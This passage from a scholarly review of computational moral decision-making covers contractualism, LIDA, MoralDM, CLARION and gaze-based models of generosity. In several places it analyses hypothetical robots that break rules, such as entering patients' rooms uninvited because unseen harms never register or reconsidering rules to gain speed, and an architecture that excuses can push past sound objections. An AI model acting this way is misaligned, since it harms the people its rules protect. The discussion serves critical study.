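|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Talks between those affected | Asking what each person would accept | Following a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency setting priorities | Asking whether others would feel valued enough | Cost-benefit reasoning with settled weights |
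| Which actions are allowed | A legislature passing a law | Asking what would happen if everybody did it | Following a known rule |

Cost-benefit reasoning and rule-following are therefore both shortcuts here. Both save the agent from working out a bargain, but cost-benefit reasoning still requires it to predict what each action will do, while following a known rule does not.

The theory explains exceptions to rules well. A doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the victim would presumably consent if able to. Similarly, a robot outside a patient's door could consider whether the person the rule protects would want it kept. In an experiment by Levine and others, people judged somebody who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue when the neighbour couldn't be reached. Their judgments depended on whether the neighbour's share would be large enough to win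 their agreement. A model that simulated bargaining fitted the answers better than models based on rules or welfare.

### When more effort should pay

Levine and colleagues predict that people will be more likely to use effortful methods in three circumstances. The first is an unusual situation, which agreements made for ordinary cases are less likely to fit. (Novelty also triggers deliberation in LIDA, a general design for an artificial mind.) The second is when the stakes are high, because a poor answer has worse consequences. The third is when people expect to gain personally from reopening a settled standard, as an employee might if they want a vacant office and would lose it under a seniority rule.

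This kind of self-interest would be bad to copy into a machine. A delivery robot rewarded for speed would find reasons to reconsider the rules that slow it down. In unusual cases, the robot may also know too little about the people involved to imagine what they would accept. It should then ask someone, because further reasoning won't supply the missing facts.

Rules are predicted to help when similar situations keep coming up, as with parking or tipping. Cost-benefit reasoning with settled weights is predicted to help when the same people deal with each other in ever-changing situations, as friends and colleagues do.

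Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turned the idea into a formula that an artificial agent might use. For each available method *m*, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain, the agent estimates

E[Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*(*m*)]

and picks the method with the highest result. Each Δ*u* is one person's gain from the arrangement that the method leads to, and *C* is the cost of using the method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people for information.

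The formula has a technical weakness, because its choice can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose a rule gives two people gains of 3 each, simulated bargaining gives them 4 each, and the formula subtracts 5 for bargaining and nothing for the rule. Bargaining scores higher, with 16 − 5 = 11 against 3 × 3 = 9. If the units are twice as large, every number halves. The rule then scores higher, with 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, although the situation is the same. Taking the square root of the product before subtracting would prevent this reversal. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one of several possibilities, so the weakness is not an argument against the general idea.

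A more basic problem is that an agent can't know exactly what a simulated negotiation would reveal until it has run one, so it needs clues that take little computation. The same team used two, unusualness and stakes, in a test of four language models. The models judged 240 cases, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to an unreachable research collaborator. In half the cases, the rule and the simulated negotiation gave the same verdict, while in the other half everyone would benefit if the model broke the rule. The team instructed the models in one prompt to apply rules, in another to simulate a negotiation, and in a third to consider how unusual and how serious the case was and then choose between the two methods. In a fourth prompt, it asked only for a verdict.

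Applying rules took little text and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulated bargaining took the most text and was almost always right on both. Models that chose their own method fell between the two, and tended to use rules on easy cases and bargaining on hard ones. The smallest model benefited most from choosing its method.

So a language model can sort cases by how much thought they need, at least when the cases come in two clear types. The accuracy scores mean less than they seem to, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and defined them as what an ideal bargain would produce. A prompt to simulate bargaining was bound to do well by that measure, provided the models could follow it.

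### What the critics say

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. In one, *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that the theory's claim about saving effort can be separated from its claim about bargaining. People might instead use shortcuts to bring about the best consequences overall, which would equally explain why they have both rules and calculations. They seem to be right. Evidence that people save effort does not show what they are trying to approximate, and only cases where the two aims lead to different judgments can show that. The blue house is one such case, and it favours bargaining, but it involves property and payment, where people are used to thinking in terms of deals. The objection matters less for machines, and Levine, Franklin and colleagues hope that researchers with other moral aims will borrow the approach.

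*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes the account of how people choose a method. It argues that computational capacity alone does not determine the choice, because people prefer some kinds of judgment to others and stored responses persist. Tinghög and colleagues' results also count against the account, which predicts that people will switch to easier methods when thinking takes more effort. Neither deadlines nor mental load changed the answers to their dilemmas. A defender of the account could reply that trolley problems are simple enough to think through even under pressure.

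Trolley problems are also hard for the theory to explain. Neither the man on the footbridge nor the lone worker on the side track would agree to be killed. If everybody had to agree beforehand, without knowing where they would be standing, they would presumably accept both acts, since each person would have a five in six chance of being among those saved. Neither kind of agreement explains why most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. A stored rule against violence would explain it, but the theory predicts that people will look beyond their stored rules when lives are at stake.

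In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd objects that people make many moral judgments about beings who cannot bargain, more than Levine and colleagues acknowledge. The contractualist approach also has difficulty with people who have little bargaining power. The Nash bargaining solution gives less to whoever would suffer most if talks failed, so a very low wage counts as acceptable for a worker with no alternative. A hospital robot that reasoned this way could give the least help to the patients who need it most.

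Levine and colleagues had already conceded that the theory doesn't cover parents' duties to their children, since an infant has no bargaining power, or the condemnation of harmless taboo violations. They suggest several explanations for concern about distant strangers. People may extend a standard beyond the relationships it was made for, as when a shopkeeper treats a passing tourist like a regular customer. They may want a reputation for generosity, or they may imagine an agreement made without knowing who will be strong and who will be weak. The last explanation might bring in future generations, but only by removing everyone's bargaining power, which makes the theory look much less like a theory of bargaining. In their response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues treat the commentaries as clarifying the theory's limitations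 and as a starting point for revising it.

### Learning from results the agent can see

A learned arbitrator depends entirely on *R*, the judgment of whether an outcome was good or bad, which somebody has to supply. Tahmasebi and colleagues supplied it themselves in their model, using two fixed values. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and recommend measuring how participants experience the outcomes. That is sensible for a psychologist but won't work for a robot, which needs to know how good an outcome was, not how somebody felt about it.

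The choice of *R* also settles part of the moral question in advance. If *R* counts only injuries and recoveries, following a rule can raise *R* only through its effects on health, and a robot that breaks a promise to a dying patient loses nothing. If the designer subtracts a penalty from *R* for each broken promise, the designer has decided how much promises matter, which is a large part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

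Even with an agreed standard, the robot can learn only from the results it observes. Suppose it starts entering rooms without permission to deliver medicine sooner. Each time, one patient benefits and the robot records +1. Other patients hear about it, and 200 patients on the ward each feel slightly less secure in their rooms, a loss of 0.02 apiece. The total loss is 4, so the true result is −3, but the robot doesn't record the loss because no patient is upset enough to complain. With *α* at 0.5, the value it assigns to breaking the rule rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. More experience makes the estimate worse because the errors are all in the same direction and don't average out.

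Delayed feedback causes a similar problem. If a family complains on Friday about something the robot did on Monday, a simple learner will attribute the complaint to whichever strategy it used last, even if the robot followed every rule on Friday.

The arbitrator can even penalize good reasoning. A robot that foresaw the patients' unease would leave the door shut and record nothing, while one that didn't would go in and record +1, so the second robot's method would look better on its record. The same could happen to people. Maier and colleagues' participants learned from consequences that the experimenters showed them, but in ordinary life people can often see whom a successful lie pleased without being able to identify anyone it harmed.

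An agent deciding whether to follow a rule can use universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. One driver who uses the empty shoulder of a jammed highway gets home early. If everyone did so, nobody would gain and ambulances could not get through. Most drivers can imagine this, though none could learn it from a single trip. The question is a practical one for robots, since a manufacturer may install one learned policy in thousands of machines. Levine, Franklin and colleagues describe universalization as promising for getting AI systems to share a common resource. The method still requires a sound model of how people would react, and the agent will not see results that would correct the model's errors.

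An agent can also treat the existence of a rule as evidence that it serves a purpose. Levine and colleagues argue that people work out what a rule is for by asking why anyone would have agreed to it. A coffee shop line, for example, exists to share out the waiting, so a customer who has already waited and got the wrong drink may go back to the front, but one who is merely in a hurry may not. A robot that understood the door rule as protecting the patient's privacy and rest would have grounds for entering after a cry, but not for entering to save time. The robot could also start with a high value for following rules and a small learning rate, so that a few lucky violations would not change its habits. But it would then be equally slow to abandon a bad rule, and some rules survive because they suit the powerful.

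Human correction is another source of evidence. In two experiments in *Moral decision making on the fly*, participants learned new moral rules from feedback that corrected their decisions. A nurse who tells the robot that it should have knocked can consider harms the robot will never observe. The robot then learns the nurse's standard, with any oversights it contains. Correction also reduces the need for experiment. A robot that learns only from results has to break some rules on real patients to find out what happens.

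## Cognitive architectures that contain both fast reactions and deliberation

Before the hospital robot can weigh a rule against the likely outcomes, it has to recognise the cry, remember that there is a rule about doors, and notice in time that the two conflict. A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind that specifies its memories, its processes and how they interact. Its designers therefore have to work out how each of these steps happens.

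*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how an architecture of this kind might make moral decisions. It describes LIDA, which Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed from IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors. Wallach, Franklin and Allen wanted an agent that would take account of as much morally relevant information as it could in the time available, rather than one programmed with utilitarianism or any other moral theory. They argued that LIDA could do this largely with the mechanisms it used for every other decision.

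LIDA follows global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Groups of these processes compete for attention. The content of the winning group enters a "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all the other processes so that they can help deal with it. Baars identifies this broadcast with consciousness. Franklin's group uses "conscious" only in this functional sense and takes no position on whether a machine could experience anything.

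### One cycle outside the door

LIDA runs in short cycles of perceiving, attending and acting. Franklin's group estimates that a cycle takes a person about 300 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so a person completes five to ten a second. One cycle outside the patient's door might go as follows.

The robot's sensors pick up a thud and a raised voice. Simple detectors pass activation, a number that represents an item's current importance, to the nodes for "fall", "cry" and "patient" in perceptual memory. Each node also has a base level of activation that reflects how useful it has been. Nodes whose total activation exceeds a threshold enter the workspace, where the robot assembles a model of its situation. There they bring up related memories, such as the patient's hip operation on Tuesday. Small special-purpose programs called codelets combine the new perceptions, the memories and what is left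 of the previous model. The updated model represents a patient with a weak hip who may have fallen behind a door that the robot must not open uninvited.

This model contains more than the robot can act on at once. Each attention codelet looks for one kind of content and gathers what it finds into a coalition. One coalition might contain the cry and the patient, another the door and the privacy rule, and a third the late delivery. The robot selects the coalition with the highest activation and broadcasts its content to the rest of the system.

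The robot uses the broadcast mainly to find an action. Procedural memory holds templates, each with a context, an action, an expected result and a numerical estimate of how reliably the action produces that result. Templates whose contexts match the broadcast become candidates, and the robot selects one, for example the template for calling a nurse.

A consideration can therefore be in the robot's model and still have little effect on its actions, because it lost the competition for attention. This is one place where empathy could change a decision, by making another person's interests more likely to receive attention.

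A choice made in a single cycle is LIDA's counterpart to a moral intuition. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) follow Haidt in calling such choices "judgments" and note that they may be mere prejudices. LIDA's templates differ from the model-free values that Cushman proposed as the source of intuitions, because each template includes an expected result and a number that measures reliability, not past reward. Fast and slow decisions in LIDA differ in how many cycles they take, but both can depend on what an action is likely to cause. This fits Railton's view of intuition better than Cushman's.

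LIDA's design also includes quicker routes to action. One is an alarm, which bypasses the workspace and takes less than about 50 milliseconds, as when a driver brakes because another car cuts in. Another is used for practised skills such as running, where each movement triggers the next and the runner can attend to the scenery.

### How feelings steer attention and action

Feelings provide all of LIDA's motivation, and it has no separate list of drives. Each feeling is a node with a fixed positive or negative valence, so the distress of holding one's breath too long and the relief of breathing again are two different nodes. A node's activation represents how strong the feeling is at that moment. Franklin's group reserves the word "emotion" for feelings with cognitive content, so embarrassment at a remark is an emotion but thirst is not.

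A feeling can change which coalition wins. Suppose activations add up, and the coalition about the late delivery has an activation of 0.5 while the one about the cry has 0.3. If the sound of the cry also activates a "concern" node with an activation of 0.4, the cry's coalition rises to 0.7 and wins, so the broadcast includes concern. If the template for calling a nurse has concern in its context, that template also gains activation, and the robot becomes more likely to call.

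A feeling with negative valence can encourage action. Concern is unpleasant, but here it draws the agent's attention to the patient and makes help more likely. A feeling's effect depends on the templates that the agent has learned or its designer has supplied.

The same mechanism can produce bad behaviour. Wallach and colleagues point out that negative feelings can attach automatically to people outside the agent's own group. Attention then strengthens the link, because LIDA learns from whatever it broadcasts. Stronger feelings increase this learning, up to the point where they interfere with it. A robot that associated one group of visitors with trouble would notice them more often, and the association could grow each time.

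### Deliberating over many cycles

Franklin's group based LIDA's slower decisions on William James's 1890 description of deliberate choice as a contest between thoughts that propose an action, object to it or support it. In LIDA, attention codelets fill these roles, and each has to win the competition before it can affect the decision.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with an employee who wants to copy Photoshop, an expensive program that the company licenses, onto a home computer. When a proposer wins the competition, the idea of copying comes to mind, which starts a timer and puts the proposal into the workspace. The agent associates copying with stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule against stealing from memory, and an objector builds a coalition around the idea that copying would be theft. When this objection wins, it stops and resets the timer. A supporter then introduces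 the idea that the copy would be used for company projects, and the timer starts again. The next objection is that the copy would also be used for personal projects, the next supporting idea is that most of the work would be for the company, and so on. If the timer runs out before another objection wins, the agent almost certainly copies the program, barring an emergency.

The exchange could go on forever, so the design has several ways to end it. Every codelet loses some activation each time it wins. The timekeeper, the codelet that runs the timer, also allows a little less time after each restart. An approaching deadline shortens the time further. A supervising process could also stop the deliberation once it has gone on long enough and choose an option, although nobody had programmed it in 2010.

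Because the timer shrinks at each restart, it can become too short for an objection to win. Suppose it first runs for 8 cycles and loses 2 at each restart, and an objection always needs 5 cycles to win. The first objection wins in time. After an excuse, the timer runs for 6 cycles, and the next objection also wins in time. After a second excuse, the timer runs for 4 cycles, and the agent copies the program before another objection can win. Excluding the time for the excuses, this takes 14 cycles, or about 1.5 to 3 seconds.

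Neither excuse had to be good. A poor excuse may provoke an objection, but every excuse has the same effect on the timer, so an agent that keeps producing them can overcome a sound objection. This is a poor way for a robot to decide whether to break a rule, though it may be fairly realistic as psychology, since Haidt's participants also defended their verdicts with whatever reasons came to mind.

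The remedy is to give important objections more strength. A rule against killing might have strong links to shame or fear, so that it outlasts a weak proposal and forces the agent to find a better one. The employee, for example, might ask the company to buy another licence. But somebody has to set these strengths, or the agent has to learn them, and nothing in LIDA ensures that they match the moral importance of the objections. Wallach and colleagues accept this and describe the model as morally neutral.

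It is also debatable whether this process counts as reasoning. The 2011 article concedes that such a contest could be merely a battle of urges, and suggests that it becomes deliberation when the competing items correspond to reasons. The rule against stealing affects the outcome, because without it the timer might run out sooner, but an urge could have the same effect. To show that the agent had reasoned, its designers would need evidence that it responded to what the rule meant, for example by dropping the objection on learning that the licence allowed a second copy.

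### From novelty to habit

LIDA deliberates when a situation seems new, because no existing template fits well enough for it to decide in one cycle. In the Photoshop example, the licence might allow one user to install the program both at work and at home. If the agent meets this situation often enough, it can learn a template for copying in that context and then copy without deliberating. According to Wallach and colleagues, it must first have chosen to copy through deliberation at least once.

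Prohibitions can become automatic in a similar way. After applying the rule against stealing to many similar cases, the agent may form a single node for "don't copy software without a licence", with links to negative feelings. When the agent encounters such software again, that node enters the workspace along with the perception of the software and suppresses the codelets that would have proposed copying, so the agent never considers it.

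This saves time but makes exceptions harder to notice. If the robot's rule about closed doors became automatic, it could suppress the proposal to enter before the robot considered the cry. Perceived novelty is also an unreliable signal. If a software company changes its licence to allow only one installation, but the package looks the same, the agent may keep copying the software out of habit. In the theory of resource-rational contractualism, high stakes are another reason to think harder. In LIDA, high stakes matter only if the agent represents them in a way that affects the competition, perhaps through a strong feeling.

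The design includes a way to learn from mistakes. When the agent acts, it creates an expectation codelet, which looks for differences between the predicted result and the actual one. If the newly installed program failed to run, that would draw the agent's attention and weaken the habit. But a copy that worked and broke the licence would not draw its attention unless the agent had also formed an expectation about keeping to the licence.

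### What has actually run

Much of this was still a plan in 2010. Franklin's group had programmed parts of LIDA but had not yet designed its mechanism for learning what to attend to, or the codelets that would respond to morally relevant information. Wallach and colleagues expected some of these codelets to read people's faces and voices. LIDA had no theory of mind, meaning a way to represent what others believe and intend, and the group had postponed work on language. IDA had run, but it deliberated about jobs for sailors, not moral questions.

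Four years later, in *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) distinguished the working software from the theory. Programmers could use the software to build agents that perceived, attended and acted within a single cycle. Feelings, deliberation and most kinds of learning were still only concepts in LIDA, although IDA had included working versions of deliberate choice and of learning new procedures. The group tested LIDA with four agents, none of which made moral choices. The agents simulated laboratory experiments on reaction time, attention and whether people perceive in separate moments.

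The software came closest to making moral decisions in CareBot, a simulated care robot described by Madl and Franklin in *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015). CareBot moves around a simple two-dimensional world containing patients, a kitchen, medicine and a power socket. It fetches things, recharges itself and alerts a carer if a patient has no vital signs. In one example, it is taking food to a patient when another patient calls out. The delivery would normally win the competition for attention, but if the call signalled a medical emergency, the call's higher activation would send CareBot to the caller instead.

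| Part of a moral decision | State of the LIDA software in 2014–15 |
|---|---|
| Perceiving, attending and acting in one cycle | Working |
| Feelings that guide attention and action | Design only |
| Deliberation with proposers and objectors | Design only, though IDA had a working version |
| Trying out actions in imagination | Design only |
| Applying explicit moral rules | Design only |
| Learning what to attend to | Planned |

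Madl and Franklin also discuss a patient with diabetes who asks for a sugary dessert. A designer could have sugary food activate the concern node, so that the robot alerts a carer instead of handing over the dessert. If the robot could not reach anyone, it would need to weigh the patient's right to choose against the danger to their health, which the software could not yet do. This is a serious gap because a quick reaction would reflect only one of these considerations.

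Their plan for utilitarian decisions has a similar weakness. The robot would simulate how each option affected everyone involved, but this takes too much computation when there are many people, so the designer would have to limit how many it considered. Beyond that limit, the robot would fall back on its quick reactions, so it would stop calculating consequences in the cases that affected the most people.

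Madl and Franklin propose that developers make the robot safer by writing a test for each of its functions and repeating all the tests after every change. One test might require the robot to help a patient who has fallen. If the developers later teach the robot to recharge when its battery is low, and it then heads for the socket instead of the patient, it will fail the test and they will see the problem. This is sensible, but the tests can only catch failures in situations that somebody thought to include.

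Later projects have applied global workspace theory to agents built on language models. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists several, including CogniPair, which simulates speed dating and hiring, and a design by Romero and colleagues inspired by LIDA. The article itself uses the theory's pattern of competition and broadcast as an engineering technique, not as a model of the mind. Because a system may contain a component called a workspace without depending on it as the theory describes, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) offers a causal protocol for testing whether a language model computes through a global workspace.

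### MoralDM: principles, precedents and protected values

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues took a narrower approach in MoralDM, a program from 2008 that decides written moral dilemmas. A language system, with some human help, turns each story into formal statements. The program then combines these with about 1.2 million stored facts about everyday objects, people and events.

MoralDM uses two methods at once. One part of the program applies general principles to the options and their consequences, while another searches for a solved case with a similar structure and applies its answer to the new case. If only one part reaches an answer, the program uses it. If the two disagree, the program uses the answer based on principles. This arbitration is much simpler than LIDA's, and an observer can easily trace which part settled a given case.

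The program also represents protected values, which people refuse to trade off against other goods. In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original study left the convoy on its route.

MoralDM reproduces this by comparing outcomes only roughly when a protected value is involved. Suppose it normally prefers an outcome that saves twice as many people, but requires a fiftyfold difference when an option would violate a protected value. A tenfold difference is then too small to count, so the program chooses not to act. It could still act if the difference were large enough, so the protected value makes trade-offs harder without ruling them out.

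Dehghani's team ran MoralDM on eight dilemmas from psychological studies, and it made the same choice as most participants in all eight. Random choices between two options would do this only once in 256 attempts. Its analogy component also improved as the team gave it more solved cases. These results show that MoralDM works on the kind of problem it was built for, but they are weaker evidence about how people think, because the team designed the program to reproduce findings from this kind of research.

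### CLARION: motives at two levels

CLARION, an architecture by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, divides knowledge into two levels. The explicit level contains rules that a person could put into words, and the implicit level consists of neural networks that learn from experience. Both levels contribute to decisions, so an agent may act partly on a rule and partly on a tendency it can't explain.

Sun's account of moral judgment begins with motives. CLARION agents have basic drives, such as avoiding danger, and social ones, such as fairness and caring for others. A drive's strength is roughly the product of how strongly the situation calls for it and how far it is from being satisfied. Strong drives influence which goal the agent adopts, and the goal shapes its action. At the patient's door, the cry might strengthen a drive to care for others, and the sign might strengthen a drive to respect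 authority.

This separates motives from the speed of a decision. A person can refuse to push the man off the footbridge because of a quick aversion or a considered belief in fairness, and a motive to help can also operate through fast reactions or deliberation.

Sun and Bretz later tested this idea by simulating experiments on moral dilemmas, including data that researchers had used to argue that emotion and reason compete. Their motive-based model reproduced these data, and they report that it also explained a wider range of findings than a model in which emotion and reason conflict. This supports their model, but a model with many drives also has more ways to fit known results. A stronger test would use new dilemmas and fix the strengths of the drives beforehand.

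### Could these models fit any result?

Critics can make a similar complaint about architectures in general, that their designers can adjust them to explain almost any behaviour. LIDA's account of moral decisions is vulnerable to this complaint. Until somebody specifies the activations and the rate at which they fade, one can say that the objection faded too quickly if the employee copies Photoshop, or that it was strong if the employee doesn't. Designers can also keep adding codelets, which Wallach and colleagues regard as an advantage.

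In LIDA's terms, the act in most trolley problems is the proposal and the rule against killing is the objection. A deadline shortens the timer, so it should favor the proposal and make people more willing to push. Tinghög and colleagues found that deadlines did not change people's answers, but a defender of LIDA could fit the model to this result by arguing that the objection to killing arises so fast that a shorter timer makes no difference.

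Franklin and colleagues want to find one set of internal parameters that works across many different experiments, and they took their starting values from neuroscience. If an agent had to keep the same values in every experiment, its predictions could clearly fail. In an experiment that required pressing a button when a light turned green, the agent's cycle took 283 milliseconds on average, compared with about 200 for people. The researchers suggest that people were faster because they could anticipate the light, which the agent could not. They offered this explanation after the result, but it can be tested, because the gap should shrink when people cannot predict when the light will change.

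The same approach could work for moral decisions. Researchers could estimate how fast objections fade in decisions such as what to drink, then use that figure to predict how people respond to moral objections. The LIDA team had not done this by 2015. MoralDM was easier to prove wrong because it had to give a definite answer to each of its eight dilemmas. Using a language system to read the stories also left its designers less room to tailor each description to the program.

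In LIDA, learning requires attention, and an action can become a habit only after the agent has deliberated over it. The second claim seems doubtful for moral judgment, since many people immediately condemn the siblings in Haidt's story without ever having thought the matter through. Wallach and colleagues allow for innate responses as well as learned ones, which would explain such cases but also makes the claim harder to refute.

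### Do moral decisions need a module of their own?

Wallach and colleagues argue that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for other decisions, though they allow that some kinds of moral decision may need additional mechanisms. In LIDA, the thought that copying software is stealing works the same way as the thought that orange juice is too sweet. Both are objections that stop the timer if they win attention.

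The Photoshop example makes this plausible for everyday moral choices, which largely involve noticing, remembering and comparing things. But the example exists only on paper. A running agent would be better evidence, particularly if its designers could show that it made acceptable moral choices without specifically moral mechanisms hidden in its design. Codelets that look for morally relevant information might count as such mechanisms. In 2010 the authors did not yet know whether these would differ from other codelets.

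Treating moral objections like any others is also hard to reconcile with Ayars's distinction between disliking an act and thinking it wrong. LIDA can make the objection to stealing stronger than the objection to sweet juice, but greater strength alone would not make the objection moral.

Protected values are a harder case. MoralDM needed a special way of comparing outcomes to reproduce people's refusal to trade them off. A LIDA designer could instead try giving the relevant rule a very high activation. But every objection loses activation each time it wins, so somebody who kept proposing the same forbidden trade might eventually get it accepted. Unless the proposals always lost activation first, the designer would have to exempt certain objections from this loss, and that exemption would be a special mechanism for protected values.

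Moral decisions also depend on what other people believe and intend. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong drug by mistake is less to blame than one who does it on purpose. LIDA could not represent this difference in 2010, but Wallach and colleagues believed they might be able to build a theory of mind from its existing modules. Doing so would support their claim about general mechanisms much better than the Photoshop example can.

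## Empathy as a control on what a decision takes into account

In LIDA, a feeling of concern can help a patient's cry win the competition for the robot's attention. This is one way empathy might affect a decision, but people use the word for several capacities, and an agent could have one without the others.

Affective empathy means sharing or simulating what another person feels, such as a patient's fear. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels, wants or believes. A nurse who realises that a patient is keeping quiet out of embarrassment has used cognitive empathy, whether or not the nurse feels embarrassed too. In his essay *Against Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Paul Bloom criticises empathy as a moral guide, and by "empathy" he mainly means the affective kind.

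Concern for someone's welfare means wanting them to be better off. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues defined empathy as an emotional response to how well or badly another person is doing, but the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011), in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?*, suggests that "concern" is a better name for this response. A swindler may understand a victim's hopes perfectly but have no concern for the victim. Someone who shares a stranger's distress may find it so unpleasant that they walk away. People also give money to prevent malaria without feeling its symptoms themselves.

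### Noticing an interest and giving it weight

Any of these capacities could change a decision by changing which interests the agent notices. This is an effect on attention, the agent's selection of some available information to process further while ignoring or discounting the rest. Empathy could also change the value weight of another person's interests, meaning how much they count once the agent has noticed them.

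Two hospital robots might both drive past a patient's cry for different reasons. One filters out sounds from behind closed doors, so the patient's pain never enters its calculation. The other registers the cry and recognises that the patient is in pain, but places almost no value on relieving it. Better hearing could help only the first robot, while raising the value placed on patients' welfare could help only the second. A nurse could tell them apart by announcing that a patient has fallen, since only the first robot would turn back.

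People are harder to sort in this way, because what they notice depends partly on what they care about. Researchers therefore need a model that includes both attention and value weight, and a measure of attention that does not depend on the choice.

### How looking can change a choice

In an evidence accumulation model, evidence for each option builds up over time, with some random error in each new piece, until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. A high threshold makes decisions slower but less likely to depend on chance. To include attention, researchers count the information a person is looking at in full and discount everything else.

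Suppose an offer would cost the chooser 4 and give another person 8. The chooser puts a weight of 1 on their own outcomes and 0.4 on the other person's, and whatever they are not looking at counts for only 0.3 of its usual amount. If they divide their gaze evenly, each figure counts in full half the time and at 0.3 the other half, an average of 0.65. The average evidence for accepting is then

0.65 × 1 × (−4) + 0.65 × 0.4 × 8 = −2.6 + 2.08 = −0.52

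so the chooser will usually refuse. If they spend 80% of the time looking at the other person's gain, that gain counts at 0.86 on average and their own cost at 0.44:

0.44 × 1 × (−4) + 0.86 × 0.4 × 8 = −1.76 + 2.75 = 0.99

Now they will usually accept, although they care about the other person exactly as much as before. They become more likely to accept than refuse when about 60% of their gaze is on the other person's gain.

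A change in value weight could have the same result. If the chooser looked at both figures equally but raised the weight on the other person from 0.4 to 0.6, the evidence would be +0.52. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether the chooser had come to care more about the other person or had just looked longer at the other's gain. Attention also cannot lead the chooser to accept if the weight is too low. With a weight of 0.1, a chooser who knew the cost would refuse even after looking only at the other's gain, because the evidence would be 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

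### Sharing money under a deadline

Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, fitted a model of this kind to people's eye movements. They used a modified dictator game, in which one person decides how much money another receives and the other has no say. Each of 60 participants judged 160 proposals to give them and an anonymous partner amounts between $0 and $100. If they rejected a proposal, both got $50. One person's gain always meant a loss for the other, and the researchers called a choice generous if the participant gave up money so that the partner got more. Participants had 1.5 seconds to decide on half the trials and 10 seconds on the rest. They were paid according to one randomly chosen decision.

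If people are selfish by intuition and generous only on reflection, time pressure should make them more selfish, whereas if they are generous by intuition, it should make them more generous. In this experiment, people chose generously 37% of the time under pressure and 41% of the time without it, but the difference did not appear in either of two replications. Individuals did change when they had more time, with the people who had been most selfish under pressure becoming less selfish and the most generous becoming less generous.

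Where participants looked first may explain this. Under time pressure, participants as a group looked more at their own amount during the first 0.3 seconds, but with more time they had no significant early preference. People who looked early at their own amount made fewer generous choices, particularly under time pressure.

In the model, the evidence for accepting a proposal at each moment is

*V* = *A*(self) · *w*(self) · $Self + *A*(other) · *w*(other) · $Other + *w*(fairness) · |$Self − $Other| + noise

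where *A* is 1 for the amount the person is looking at and 1 − *θ* for the other amount. The earlier example corresponds to a *θ* of 0.7. Teoh and colleagues also assumed that an amount counts for nothing until the person has looked at it once. This makes the first look especially powerful, because for a moment the chooser knows only one side of the offer.

The same example shows how a deadline could matter. If we leave out fairness and noise, and the chooser looks at the two figures in turn, a first look at the other's gain adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the total. After that, each look at the chooser's own cost lowers the total by 4 − 0.3 × 3.2 = 3.04, and each look at the other's gain raises it by 3.2 − 0.3 × 4 = 2. The chooser accepts when the total reaches the threshold and refuses when it falls equally far below zero.

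| What the chooser sees first | Threshold of 3 (hurried) | Threshold of 5 (unhurried) |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's gain | Accepts after 1 look | Refuses after 12 looks |
| Their own cost | Refuses after 1 look | Refuses after 3 looks |

What people look at first determines their choice only when they are short of time. Consistent with this, time pressure greatly lowered people's decision thresholds in the fitted model. It hardly changed the weight they gave to their partner's outcomes. It raised the weights on self-interest and fairness, but these changes did not predict who became more or less generous.

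The model also predicted that people who put more weight on the partner's outcomes would look at the partner's amount sooner, and they did, especially under pressure. The researchers fitted the model to half the trials and used it to predict how each person's generosity would change under pressure in the other half. These predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.48, compared with only 0.22 for a rival model that ignored gaze and instead allowed for people to start out leaning towards generosity or selfishness.

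The rival model had less information, since the gaze model received each person's eye movements as an input. People may also look at an amount because they are already leaning towards it. A second study, with 200 people online, addressed this problem. Participants clicked to reveal one amount at a time, and on some trials the computer decided which amount they saw first. With a three-second limit, they were more generous when they had to see the partner's amount first. When they had to wait at least three seconds before choosing, the order made no significant difference. The researchers excluded 196 other people, a large number, under rules they had set in advance, but the random order still makes this good evidence that attention can change how generous people are.

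The result also complicates dual-process theory. A person who makes a quick selfish choice may have read their own amount first and run out of time, rather than acted on a selfish intuition. Teoh and colleagues think sharing is better explained by a single process, in which people look first for the information that matters most to them, than by a fast process that gives way to a slow one. They do not rule out that the early looks are habits. Each participant's own amount was always on the same side of the screen, so that side could have come to attract their gaze automatically.

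None of this shows that empathy directs attention. Teoh and colleagues did not report a measure of empathy. Their participants saw two sums of money and knew nothing about the partner, so they had little to empathise with. The weight they gave to the partner's outcomes might come from affective empathy, concern, or a belief that one ought to share.

A better experiment would tell some participants that something bad had happened to the partner. If empathy works through attention, these participants should look at the partner's amount sooner while its fitted weight stays the same, and the effect on their choices should disappear when the computer controls what they see and for how long. If empathy works through value weight, the fitted weight should rise and the effect should remain under the same control, though empathy may well work in both ways.

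### Judging wrongs and judging sizes

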